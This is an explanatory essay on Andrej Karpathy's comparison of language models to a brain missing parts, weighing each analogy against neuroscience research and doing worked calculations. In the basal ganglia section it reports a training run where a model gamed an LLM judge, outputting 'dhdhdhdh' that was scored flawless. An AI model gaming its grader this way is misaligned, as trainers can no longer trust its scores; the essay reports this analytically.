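# Andrej Karpathy's comparison of language models to a brain with missing parts

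## What Karpathy said, and the brain parts he counted as built

Andrej Karpathy is a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later led Tesla's self-driving AI team, and then started an AI education company. In May 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, as DoNews reported in *AndrejKarpathy*. On 17 October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a long interview with him, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. About nineteen minutes into the interview, he compared today's language models to a brain with only some of its parts built.

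### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network is, in effect, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and lets each token draw on every earlier one.

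The first and largest stage of training is pre-training. The network goes through trillions of tokens from the internet and other sources, predicting each next token and having its weights adjusted towards the right answer. Karpathy thinks the model gains two separate things from this, knowledge and general procedures, such as continuing a pattern it has just encountered. The knowledge is heavily compressed. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Patel calculated that the version with 70 billion weights can store about 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy calls what remains a "hazy recollection" of the documents.

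The context window is the text a model can consult directly while it works, and it is gone when a new session starts. Karpathy likens it to working memory. A model can answer questions about a book from its training data roughly right, but its answers get much better when the user pastes in the relevant chapter.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries things, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

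### The list

Patel asked which part of human intelligence the field had "most failed to replicate". Karpathy answered, "Just a lot of it," and went through the brain region by region. The grouping below is slightly tidier than his speech, in which he gave "little checkmarks" only to the cortex and the prefrontal cortex.

| Status | Brain part | Karpathy's counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked | Cortex | The transformer |
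| Ticked | Prefrontal cortex | Reasoning traces |
| Partly there | Basal ganglia | "A bit of" reinforcement learning |
| Missing | Hippocampus | "Not obvious what that would be" |
| Missing | Amygdala (emotions and instincts) | None |
| Missing | Other ancient nuclei, which he did not name | None |
| Perhaps not needed | Cerebellum | None, and perhaps engineers can skip it |

Karpathy called such analogies imperfect, said he was unsure they were the best way to think about the question, and doubted that engineers should be trying to build a copy of the human brain. Elsewhere in the interview he described LLMs as "ghosts", not animals. He also recalled that in the years after 2012, when neural networks first became good at recognising images, people already thought they had "a check mark next to the visual cortex" and wondered about the rest of the brain.

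The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, called the answer a "type mismatch" because he wanted to know which capabilities are missing and Karpathy listed brain parts. The objection seems fair, though Karpathy returns to capabilities a few sentences later, when he says that nobody would hire one of these models as an intern. But a brain part only works as shorthand for a capability if it does roughly the same job as its supposed counterpart in the model, and that has to be checked for each part.

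### Cortex: what a rewired ferret can show

Karpathy likens the transformer to "some piece of cortical tissue" because both are general-purpose learners. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, where most perception and thought takes place. He calls it "famously very plastic" and notes that experimenters have rewired an animal's senses and the animal "learned fine". Similarly, engineers can train transformers on text, audio or video, and the same design learns the patterns in each.

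The idea that the cortex is one general-purpose material is older than the transformer. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned brain theorist, describes the neocortex as a sheet that makes up about 75 percent of the human brain and repeats much the same circuit throughout. If he is right, what an area does should depend a lot on the input it receives.

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested something close to this in ferrets, and these are almost certainly the "gruesome experiments" that Karpathy had in mind. He spoke of rewiring the visual cortex to the auditory cortex. Sur's group sent signals from the eye into the part of the brain that handles hearing, which is the reverse if one takes his wording literally. (The literal version exists too. Izraeli et al. (2002) removed the eyes of hamsters and got sound to activate structures that normally serve vision.)

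The procedure used newborn ferrets because their brains are still developing. On the ferrets' first day of life, the researchers cut off the normal supply of sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Nerve fibres from the retina then grew into it. The researchers left the connection from the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex intact, so the cortex developed in its usual place and with its usual connection to the thalamus, but received visual signals instead of sound.

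The rewired auditory cortex came to look a good deal like visual cortex. In a normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond most strongly to edges of a similar tilt, and this preferred tilt shifts gradually across the surface, turning around points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same kind of map in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. Individual cells were as sharply tuned to tilt as those in normal visual cortex. The map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre against 4.5 in three normal animals. The long sideways connections between cells were patchier than in ordinary auditory cortex but less regular than in visual cortex.

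A companion experiment, described in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), tested whether the ferrets could see with their rewired auditory cortex. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. They then destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, so that light from the part of the visual field served by that side could reach the cortex only through the auditory pathway. The ferrets still gave the response they had learned for lights. After the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting those lights but could still respond to sounds. This is convincing evidence that they had been seeing with the rewired cortex.

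"Learned fine" still slightly overstates the result. According to MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, the rewired area did the job less well than visual cortex would have, and Sur said that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate". Sarah Pallas, who began the behavioural study, reports on her Georgia State University site that her laboratory later found damage to whatever hearing function the rewired cortex still had.

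Makin and Krakauer go further and dispute the usual conclusion from the ferret experiment. They argue that cortex can never take on just any function, even early in life. Auditory and visual cortex already share a basic layout. In both, input from the thalamus arrives in the same layer, local loops amplify it, and inhibition between neighbours sharpens it. On this reading, the ferrets' auditory cortex performed much the same operation as always, but on an unfamiliar signal. The behavioural test was also undemanding, since noticing a light does not require the elaborate tilt map. It is an open question whether the prefrontal cortex, which has a different layout, could have processed input from the eye. Sur's team had itself suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar, stereotyped operations whatever the sense.

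The deflationary reading weakens Karpathy's comparison less than one might expect, because a transformer layer can also reasonably be described as a stereotyped operation that works on whatever arrives. In a decent machine version of the ferret experiment, engineers routinely take a transformer trained only on text, attach a component that turns pictures into token-like inputs, and train the combination until it can describe the pictures.

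The transformer and the cortex can both be general without being the same sort of thing. Other network designs, including convolutional and recurrent ones, also learn from images, sound and text, so generality does not single out the transformer. What is known about the mechanisms also points to differences. Training adjusts a transformer's weights by computing how each one contributed to an error across the whole network, and the weights stay fixed afterward. Cortical connections change during use, in response to local activity, in tissue full of feedback loops. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, a podcast with Subutai Ahmad of the brain-inspired computing company Numenta, continuous learning is one of the main contrasts between brains and transformers. So the tick beside "cortex" is defensible as a claim about versatility, but it is not evidence that the two work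 alike.

### Prefrontal cortex: a region or a way of working

The prefrontal cortex lies behind the forehead. Neuroscientists associate it with keeping a goal in mind, holding information for a few seconds, planning a sequence of steps, and suppressing a habitual response when a different one is needed. Patients with damage there may speak normally and remember many facts, yet keep sorting cards by colour long after the experimenter has switched the rule to shape.

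Reasoning traces give a model something like the first three of these. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so a hard problem may not fit into one step. When the model writes out intermediate results, they go into the context window, where later steps can use them. The model can set itself a subgoal, check a result, or drop a failing approach. Patel said in the interview that models seem most intelligent to him when they write something like "Oh wait, that's the wrong way to think about it."

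Reasoning traces are an awkward match for the prefrontal cortex, which is a distinct region of cortex with its own connections, through which it influences other regions. A reasoning trace is text. The same network with the same weights produces both the trace and the final answer, and no separate part does the planning. Karpathy therefore counted two different kinds of thing as built, the network itself and something the network can do when it has the right training and room to write.

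Karpathy's own experience also suggests that the tick was premature in October 2025, at least for suppressing habits. He had just written nanochat, a compact program that covers every step of building a small ChatGPT-like system. In it he used his own routine to synchronize eight graphics processors, where most programmers would use a standard tool. The coding models he used kept trying to put the standard tool back. "They couldn't get past that," he told Patel. Mowshowitz had also noticed in his own use that models return repeatedly to the usual way of doing something, even after a user has told them that this case is different. This resembles the card sorters' behavior. The complaint is about the models of autumn 2025, and more than a year of development has followed, so it is poor evidence about current ones.

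### Basal ganglia: the best-supported match

The basal ganglia are a cluster of structures deep in the brain that help select actions and form habits. Karpathy's pairing for them has the firmest support in neuroscience of any on his list, although he counts them as only partly built.

The support comes from recordings of dopamine cells, which send signals into the basal ganglia. In a well-known series of experiments, Wolfram Schultz recorded from these cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that a light announced the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, their firing dipped at the moment when the juice was due. The cells were tracking the gap between the reward the animal got and the reward it expected, which neuroscientists call the reward prediction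 error. Computer scientists already had an equation for it:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the learner expects from a given situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. When δ is positive, things went better than expected, and whatever the learner has just done becomes more likely. When it is negative, the reverse happens. Because δ has a value at every moment, a chess player who blunders on move 12 can learn from the mistake before the game ends, since V drops straight away.

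RL on language models, as Karpathy describes it, has no such running signal. In his example, a model makes a hundred parallel attempts at a maths problem with a known answer, and three get it right. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it stumbled on the answer, which Karpathy called "terrible" and "noise."

A small calculation illustrates what he means by noise. A common form of the method does use a kind of expectation, since it subtracts the batch's average score, here 0.03, from each result. Each success then counts +0.97 and each failure −0.03. Suppose a pointless detour turns up in 40 of the failures and one of the successes. Its total is 0.97 − 1.20, or −0.23, so training mildly discourages it. But if one more of the three successes happens to include the detour, the total becomes 1.94 − 1.20, or +0.74,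 and training reinforces it. The method works because luck averages out over enough problems and training favors good steps, but this takes a great many attempts.

One can also ask how much a pass/fail mark tells the learner. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, a single mark carries on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With p = 0.03 that comes to about 0.19 bits. A success is surprising and carries about 5 bits, but it is rare, and each of the many failures carries only about 0.04. All hundred marks together yield fewer than 20 bits. Even in the best case, when half of the attempts succeed, the ceiling is one bit per attempt.

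Pre-training extracts far more information per token than RL, which Karpathy describes as "sucking supervision through a straw". Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pre-training yields about 3 bits per token for most of the training period. At that rate, a 10,000-token attempt that yields 0.19 bits under RL would yield about 30,000 bits as pre-training text, roughly 150,000 times as much. Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per token measures the capacity of the finished weights instead, but even that gives a ratio of several thousand.

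The feedback RL gets from each attempt has not increased much since. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) still describes a single reward, often just success or failure, at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. As the essay's title implies, RL works anyway. Some bits are more useful than others. Every bit of reward concerns whether a solution was right, while much of what a model can learn from a random web page is, as Karpathy complains, stock tickers and junk. He does not want to give up RL. He thinks the earlier method, training models to imitate human answers, was much worse, and that RL can find solutions no person would have thought of.

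Patel asked Karpathy why trainers don't grade each step of a solution, which would give the model something closer to the brain's running signal. The difficulty is deciding automatically how much credit a half-finished solution deserves. Laboratories have tried using a second LLM as the judge, and Karpathy described one run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as flawless. Trainers can teach the judge to give this string a zero, but the new judge has other blind spots, and a model will find them with enough training. He thought such a scheme might work for ten or twenty training steps but not for a hundred or a thousand.

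Half an hour earlier, Karpathy had told Patel that humans "don't really use RL", or use it mainly for motor skills such as throwing a ball at a hoop, and not for solving problems. That fits poorly with matching RL to the basal ganglia, though the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the basal ganglia could be a reinforcement learner that handles movement. But then the RL he counts as a partly built counterpart does a different job from the basal ganglia, since laboratories use it to train models on maths and programming problems.

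Mowshowitz rejects the premise and thinks that people do use RL on intellectual tasks, because this view helps him better predict others and himself. This is thin evidence, since it is one man's impression of what predicts well. Anatomy offers some support, though, because the basal ganglia form loops with the prefrontal cortex as well as with the areas that control movement, which would be strange if reward shaped only motor skills such as throwing a ball. Mowshowitz adds that people are smarter about it than pure RL, since they choose what to practise and so curate their own training data.

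Karpathy is more convincing about what people do after they solve a problem. A person reviews the work, decides which parts were good and which wasted time, and resolves to do it differently next time. Nobody makes a hundred parallel attempts and then endorses every step of the three that succeeded. Karpathy said that nothing in the LLMs of October 2025 did this kind of review, though he had begun to see papers that attempted it. The review also helps only if the person remembers the next day what they resolved to change.

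## The hippocampus: memory that lasts beyond one session

Remembering something the next day depends on the hippocampus, a small curved structure deep inside each temporal lobe. Neuroscientists learned this largely from one patient, Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of Molaison's hippocampus on both sides, along with neighbouring tissue, to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. He could still keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*.

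Tests after the operation found no damage to his reasoning or perception, and he still remembered much of his earlier life. With practice over several days, he got better at tracing a shape in a mirror. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes other patients with similar brain damage who recalled short sequences as well as healthy people after delays of up to 12 seconds. So people can hold at least simple material in working memory, recall old memories and gradually learn a skill through practice without the hippocampus.

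### Why the brain learns at two speeds

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) give the best-known explanation for this pattern in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They propose that the hippocampus learns fast and the cortex learns slowly. During an experience, the hippocampus stores a compressed record of the cortex's activity, so that part of the experience can later bring back the whole. The cortex changes only slightly. Afterwards, during rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates that activity in the cortex, and the cortex's connections change a little more each time. After enough repetitions, the cortex can recall the memory without the hippocampus. Neuroscientists call this consolidation.

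McClelland and colleagues used a small neural network to explain why the cortex doesn't just store an event straight away. They trained the network on facts about robins, salmon, oaks and other living things, going through the facts 500 times and making a tiny adjustment each time. It came to represent similar creatures in similar ways. Then they introduced the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they drilled the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but got worse at what it already knew. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, but this did little damage. On this account, the hippocampus keeps the new memory while the cortex gradually learns it alongside what it already knows.

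Animal experiments support the idea that memories move. Rats learned to fear a place where they had received shocks. If researchers damaged the hippocampus within a day, the fear was gone, but if they waited some weeks, much of it survived. The damaged rats therefore remembered older events better than recent ones, the opposite of what ordinary forgetting would produce. In other work, researchers recorded from 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once in rats. Cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again during sleep afterwards, but not during sleep before the exploration.

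McClelland and colleagues conceded that there was little direct evidence of this replay reaching the cortex. Researchers still disagree about whether a vivid memory of a particular episode ever becomes fully independent of the hippocampus.

### Karpathy's version: the day, then sleep

Karpathy told Patel that while he is awake he is "building up a context window" of the day's events. When he sleeps, "something magical happens", and some process distils the day into the weights of his brain, a step that LLMs lack.

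This is close to the 1995 theory, but it merges working memory with the hippocampus's role, and Molaison's case separates them. Karpathy also compares the context window to working memory, yet Molaison's working memory was intact and he still forgot each day's events. Remembering breakfast at bedtime depends mostly on the hippocampus. A long context window is somewhat like both. It feeds directly into whatever the model is doing, as working memory does, and it takes in a lot of detail in a single pass, as the hippocampus does. But nothing carries over from it into the weights. In that respect, a model with fixed weights is more limited than Molaison, who could still improve with practice.

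Consolidation also takes longer than one night. It takes days or weeks in rats, and some severe human cases suggest it can take 15 years or more, because the patients lost memories from that long before the injury. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone knows how the sleep part works. That is too pessimistic about replay in general, given the recordings from rats, but he is right that they don't give engineers instructions for building it.

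Karpathy does sketch one. After a period of use, the model would go over what had happened, "analyzing it obsessively". It would write new training examples based on it, and training on those would put the lessons into the weights. Each person might have their own small set of weights, perhaps a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method leaves a large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

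W′ = W + BA

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 1/256 as many. A company could plausibly store a separate A and B for every customer.

Karpathy says the obstacle is that a model's own samples are too alike. If someone asks an LLM to reflect on a book chapter, the result looks fine, but if they ask ten times, the ten reflections are nearly the same. He said ChatGPT has "like three jokes". He calls the models "silently collapsed" because the problem isn't visible in any single sample. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse.

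A toy example shows why repetition is dangerous even without that handicap. Suppose you draw ten numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, draw ten more from the new curve, and keep going. Each fit loses a tenth of the variance on average, so only about 12 percent is left after 20 rounds. An LLM that begins with three jokes is worse off because it has little variety to start with.

Karpathy first said there might be no fundamental solution to the problem, then a few minutes later that he didn't know whether it was "super fundamental". Trainers could reward variety, but the model may then drift into rare words or a language of its own. He also thinks laboratories have little reason to try, because most paying uses don't need variety. Patel brought up a theory that dreams evolved to prevent this kind of narrowing by putting people in strange situations. Mowshowitz thought the drawbacks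 of dreaming seemed far too great for that to be the reason it evolved.

The obstacle is probably smaller for memory than for the self-made textbooks Karpathy was describing. Training on a day's work adds information the model did not generate, such as a user's corrections, error messages, and a client's decisions. But the penguin problem remains unless the developer mixes in older material, because training every night on one person's day repeats the kind of training that caused the problem in the 1995 simulation.

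### What the 35-million-fold gap measures

Patel compared the 0.07 bits per token that Llama 3's weights can store with what the model holds for each token in its context window. The first figure counts 16 bits for every weight:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

For text in the context window, the model keeps lists of numbers known as keys and values, which later tokens use to find and read earlier ones. This store is the KV cache. The model has 80 layers, and for each token every layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number:

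80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes

That is about 2.6 million bits per token, some 35 million times as much as 0.07.

The ratio correctly compares storage space, but it doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in its window. Llama 3 chooses among roughly 128,000 possible tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17 bits. The rest of the 2.6 million bits hold results that the model could recompute from the text and the weights. If a token of ordinary text carries about 3 bits of new information, that is about 40 times what the weights can store per training token. This estimate slightly overstates the weights' capacity, because a network doesn't make full use of all 16 bits in each weight.

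The calculation also gives only an average, which can obscure large differences. Mowshowitz objects that most tokens contain little that is new, so the compression may be less dramatic than it sounds. Karpathy himself said that a model can recite a random string after one or two rounds of training on it, which no person could do. Weights can therefore store a particular episode quickly. The calculation explains why a model works better from a chapter pasted into its context than from one it half-remembers, but it doesn't show whether a new memory can be added to the weights without harming the old ones.

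### Could lasting memory come more cheaply?

Patel suggested that nobody might need to design a hippocampus. The ability to learn within a context window emerged from pre-training without anyone programming it in. If developers ran RL over many linked sessions and rewarded a model for work that depended on remembering earlier sessions, perhaps it would learn to keep notes or even to train itself. Karpathy wasn't persuaded, because a model with an empty window always restarts from the same state.

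This reply works only if nothing survives the restart, but a folder of files does, and a model can learn through RL what is worth writing in it. Somebody still has to provide the folder, but the skill of using it could emerge by itself. Training that skill is harder if a single pass/fail mark has to cover 20 sessions, because the model then gets even less feedback on each step. Mowshowitz agrees that lasting memory won't appear automatically under current techniques, but thinks other techniques would produce it.

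He is generally unimpressed by the fuss about continual learning, meaning lasting learning after deployment without the developer training the model again. He says that everything can in theory go into the context window, citing Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and that developers have put remarkably little effort into better memory engineering. He thinks people's real advantage over LLMs is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples.

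If an assistant kept everything it read and wrote in a long context window, at 50,000 tokens a day it would accumulate 12.5 million tokens over 250 working days. At 320 kilobytes per token, the cache would take up about 4 terabytes for one user. Newer designs need much less space per token, and sparse attention, in which the model consults only a selection of earlier tokens, also reduces the computation. Karpathy mentioned DeepSeek's version 3.2 as an early example of sparse attention and expects to see more of it. He suspects that people have something similar in addition to consolidation.

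Limited space in the context window is the easier half of the problem. The coding models that kept putting the standard tool back in nanochat already had Karpathy's own code in their context window, so a longer window would not have helped.

### Is the transformer already a hippocampus?

Some research suggests that Karpathy overlooked a counterpart to the hippocampus within the transformer. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) showed that memory in an existing model of the hippocampus works almost exactly like a transformer's attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one.

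Their test is a walk through a grid of objects. The model starts at a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and finally west. It has to predict the next object, which is the cat because the walk has closed a square. The model has never taken that last step before, so the prediction requires both an understanding of how space works and a memory of where the cat was.

In the hippocampus model, a cue q retrieves stored memories p, each in proportion to how well it matches the cue:

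retrieved memory = Σ (q · pᵢ) pᵢ

In a transformer, a token sends out a query q, compares it with the keys k of earlier tokens, and collects their values v:

output = Σ softmaxᵢ(q · kᵢ / √d) vᵢ

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. Apart from the softmax and the separation of keys from values, the two formulas do the same thing.

Whittington and colleagues then trained a modified transformer on the walking task. Its internal codes for position came to resemble the activity of grid cells, which lie in the cortex next to the hippocampus and fire at regularly spaced spots as an animal crosses a room. Other units resembled place cells in the hippocampus, which each fire in one particular spot. But the model differed from an ordinary transformer in important ways. It learned to update its position from its own movements, whereas an ordinary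 transformer receives a code for each token's place in the text. It also used position alone to decide which memories to look up. It seems wise that the researchers base their argument on the mathematics rather than on the resemblance to real cells.

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, goes much further and argues that the transformer is an enormous hippocampus rather than a general cortex, and that the field has applied it to jobs a hippocampus never evolved to do. He points out that areas of real cortex differ in layers and cell types, while a transformer repeats one block throughout. He would keep the transformer as an episodic memory and add separate modules for vision, hearing, working memory and control.

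The anatomical point is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Transformers handle language, images and sound very well, which would be surprising if they were suited to only one of the brain's jobs. Patients with severe hippocampal damage also talk and understand speech normally. Whittington and colleagues note this and suggest that transformers may also describe language areas of the cortex, where short-term memory cells would do the lookup.

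The mathematical match covers retrieval, but a hippocampus also keeps its memories after the conversation ends and, in the 1995 theory, uses them to train the cortex. According to R&D World, DeepMind's Dharshan Kumaran credits the theory with inspiring parts of the networks that learned to play Space Invaders and Breakout. Those networks stored recent play in a buffer "akin to the hippocampus" and replayed it in mixed order, so that one run of similar experiences could not dominate the learning. But this was a training method, and an LLM in use has no such buffer for updating its weights.

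### An answer Karpathy gave in 2023

Two years before he asked "where's the hippocampus?", Karpathy suggested an answer in a talk to people building agents. He urged them to take ideas from neuroscience again, and said an agent's hippocampus might record memory traces, index them with vector embeddings and retrieve them when needed. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To find a relevant memory, the system embeds the current question and looks for the most similar stored lists.

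These remarks are from June 2023, although Wallstreetcn's *Karpathy最新Agent观点* presented them in 2026 as Karpathy's latest views on agents. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Co-founder* (2023) reported the same talk on 5 July that year, including the appeal to neuroscience and the claim that independent builders were ahead of OpenAI on agents. Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!* summarises a recording that includes the hippocampus remark. The recording's description credits a Twitter post whose ID encodes the date 24 June 2023.

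Karpathy went from a fairly definite proposal in the 2023 talk to "not obvious what that would be" in 2025. Anyone who takes the talk as new would wrongly conclude that he had found his missing part. He didn't explain the change to Patel, but his account of sleep suggests a reason. Vector retrieval finds an old note and puts it back in the context window, but it doesn't change the model that reads the note.

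### Notes in products, weights in the laboratory

Most of the memory that companies have added to their products is of this note-keeping kind. Since 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to save facts about a user, and since April 2025 it has also drawn on past conversations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a text file of project instructions at the start of a session. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) sorts agent memory by what it stores, such as past messages, durable facts, events and their outcomes, and procedures. A neuropsychologist would recognize these categories, but a developer can implement all of them as stored text.

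Such systems are useful, and people can read and correct what they contain, but they depend on the model looking in the right place. *Is Human Memory like RAG?* predicts that models will search for the same material repeatedly, or fail to search when they should and then behave badly because they lack context. These problems get worse the more an agent has to learn on the job.

Some research has models do this work while idle, as the brain does during sleep. In April 2025 a group including the company Letta described "sleep-time compute", in which a model thinks about a document before anyone asks about it and writes down useful inferences. On two sets of adapted maths problems, the model needed about a fifth as much computation to answer questions with the same accuracy. This covers Karpathy's review stage, but the results are stored as text rather than in the model's weights.

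Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, changes the network itself. It treats a model as a set of parts, some of which update often and others rarely, much as the 1995 theory divides learning between the hippocampus and cortex. Its test model, Hope, did somewhat better than a standard transformer of similar size on language and common-sense tests. The largest version had only 1.3 billion weights, a small fraction of what leading models use. Good scores on these tests also don't show that a model can remember a user's work for months.

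The closest thing to Karpathy's full recipe is SEAL, which researchers at MIT published in June 2025. A model with 7 billion weights read a passage, wrote notes on its implications, and trained on them through a LoRA. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. Trained on the passage alone, it answered 33.5 percent correctly. Adding its own notes raised that to 39.7 percent, and after RL had taught it to write notes that were better to train on, it reached 47 percent. That was slightly better than with notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, so self-made training data can work for at least a round or two. But when the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, just as the 1995 network forgot the other animals while it learned about the penguin.

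## The amygdala, the other old structures and the cerebellum

The amygdala is an almond-shaped cluster of small nuclei in each temporal lobe, just in front of the hippocampus. Karpathy listed it for Patel among the parts nobody has built and summed it up as "all the emotions and instincts", which is too broad.

The amygdala's best-studied job is learning what to be afraid of. If a rat hears a tone and then gets a shock, signals from both reach the same part of the amygdala, and the connections that carry the tone's signal grow stronger. After a few repeats, the tone alone makes the amygdala send signals to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make the rat freeze and its heart race. The amygdala also learns which things are rewarding.

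A woman known as S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. Snakes, horror films and haunted houses don't frighten her, but her intelligence is normal and she still feels happiness, anger and sadness. She panicked when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, so even fear doesn't depend entirely on the amygdala.

### A teacher inside the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which suits Karpathy's question better. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, explains the theory in an essay for Asterisk. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, starts out nearly useless and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly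 fixed at birth. It runs innate reflexes and supplies the rewards that determine what the learning subsystem gets good at.

Survival and reproduction are poor rewards for an individual animal to learn from, because it can't learn from its own death. Animals therefore evolved rewards for things that tend to help them survive and reproduce, such as warmth, play, exploration and company. These rewards differ by species, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

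Genes can't refer to concepts an animal hasn't learned yet. Marblestone gave Patel the example of a spider in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. The brainstem has a crude visual system of its own, which can detect something small and dark skittering towards the body and trigger a flinch. But you also flinch when a friend says there is a spider on your back, even though the brainstem can't understand the words.

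Byrnes's answer is that some circuits learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. One of them might receive input from thousands of neurons in the cortex and try to guess, a moment ahead, whether a flinch is coming. The simplest learning rule for such a circuit is:

Δwᵢ = η (y − p) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of one input neuron, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, p is the predicted chance of a flinch, y is 1 if the flinch happens and 0 if it doesn't, and η is a small step size. Neurons that are often active before a flinch and rarely at other times end up with strong connections. Some of these neurons will represent spiders, and they also respond to the word "spider". The learning rule needs no prior information about where they are. Byrnes calls these circuits Thought Assessors and suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, including some for friendship, status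 and the urge to laugh.

This puts the amygdala mostly on the learning side. Marblestone told Patel that parts of it work as predictors of this kind, and Byrnes also classes it as a learning structure. According to the Asterisk essay, which doesn't mention the amygdala, the Thought Assessors are probably mainly in the "extended striatum", a term that can include part of the amygdala. Chen and Macosko (2026) adopt the same two-part division in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* and also leave the amygdala out of their main lists. But their map of mouse brain cells marks the striatum, olfactory cortex and "cortical subplate" as learning centres, and the standard mouse atlas lists the amygdala's nuclei under those three headings. Karpathy's word "instincts" is still partly right, since parts of the amygdala help control inborn mating and aggression in mice.

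If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, the amygdala is the wrong example, and the most important entry on Karpathy's list is the vague one about other ancient nuclei. LLMs would then lack a large set of reward functions, which adding another learning module would not supply. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely worked out architectures and learning rules but have neglected what to train for, preferring simple targets such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution produced the equivalent of a lot of Python code, with different targets for different brain areas at different ages. He calls this a hunch.

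### How good is the evidence for it?

Chen and Macosko offer some support from recent atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain by which genes are active. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the neurons but relatively few types, each repeated many times. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far more types for their size. One would expect this if evolution enlarged the learning parts by copying and had to design each innate drive separately. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness. In people, stimulating the midbrain and hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity.

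But a large number of cell types doesn't imply a large number of rewards. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, an innate program that needs specialised circuits to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. An LLM has no use for it. The stimulation results are better evidence for innate drives, though they don't show how those drives attach to learned concepts.

Songbirds come closer to that. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine cells signal whether each note matched the memorised version better or worse than expected. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals fade. So the reward depends on something the bird has learned, and on the social situation. The Thought Assessors remain speculative. Marblestone admits that Byrnes hasn't fully worked out their anatomy or algorithms, and thinks that testing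 them would take large brain-mapping projects.

Byrnes developed the theory mainly because of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. He expects that LLMs will fall short of general intelligence and that developers will eventually build something more like a brain, which would need its own steering subsystem. Knowing how human brains produce kindness or guilt might then help engineers design the AI's rewards. Marblestone finds this promising but concedes that it has little to offer AI safety if LLMs turn out to be enough for general intelligence, and that what steers a human brain might not steer a superintelligence.

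### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy had his own reasons to doubt that AI needs an animal's drives. His *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), published just over two weeks before the Patel interview, responded to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants machines to learn from experience as animals do. Karpathy objected that evolution has already done most of an animal's training by the time it is born. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and it would never manage this by twitching its muscles at random until something worked.

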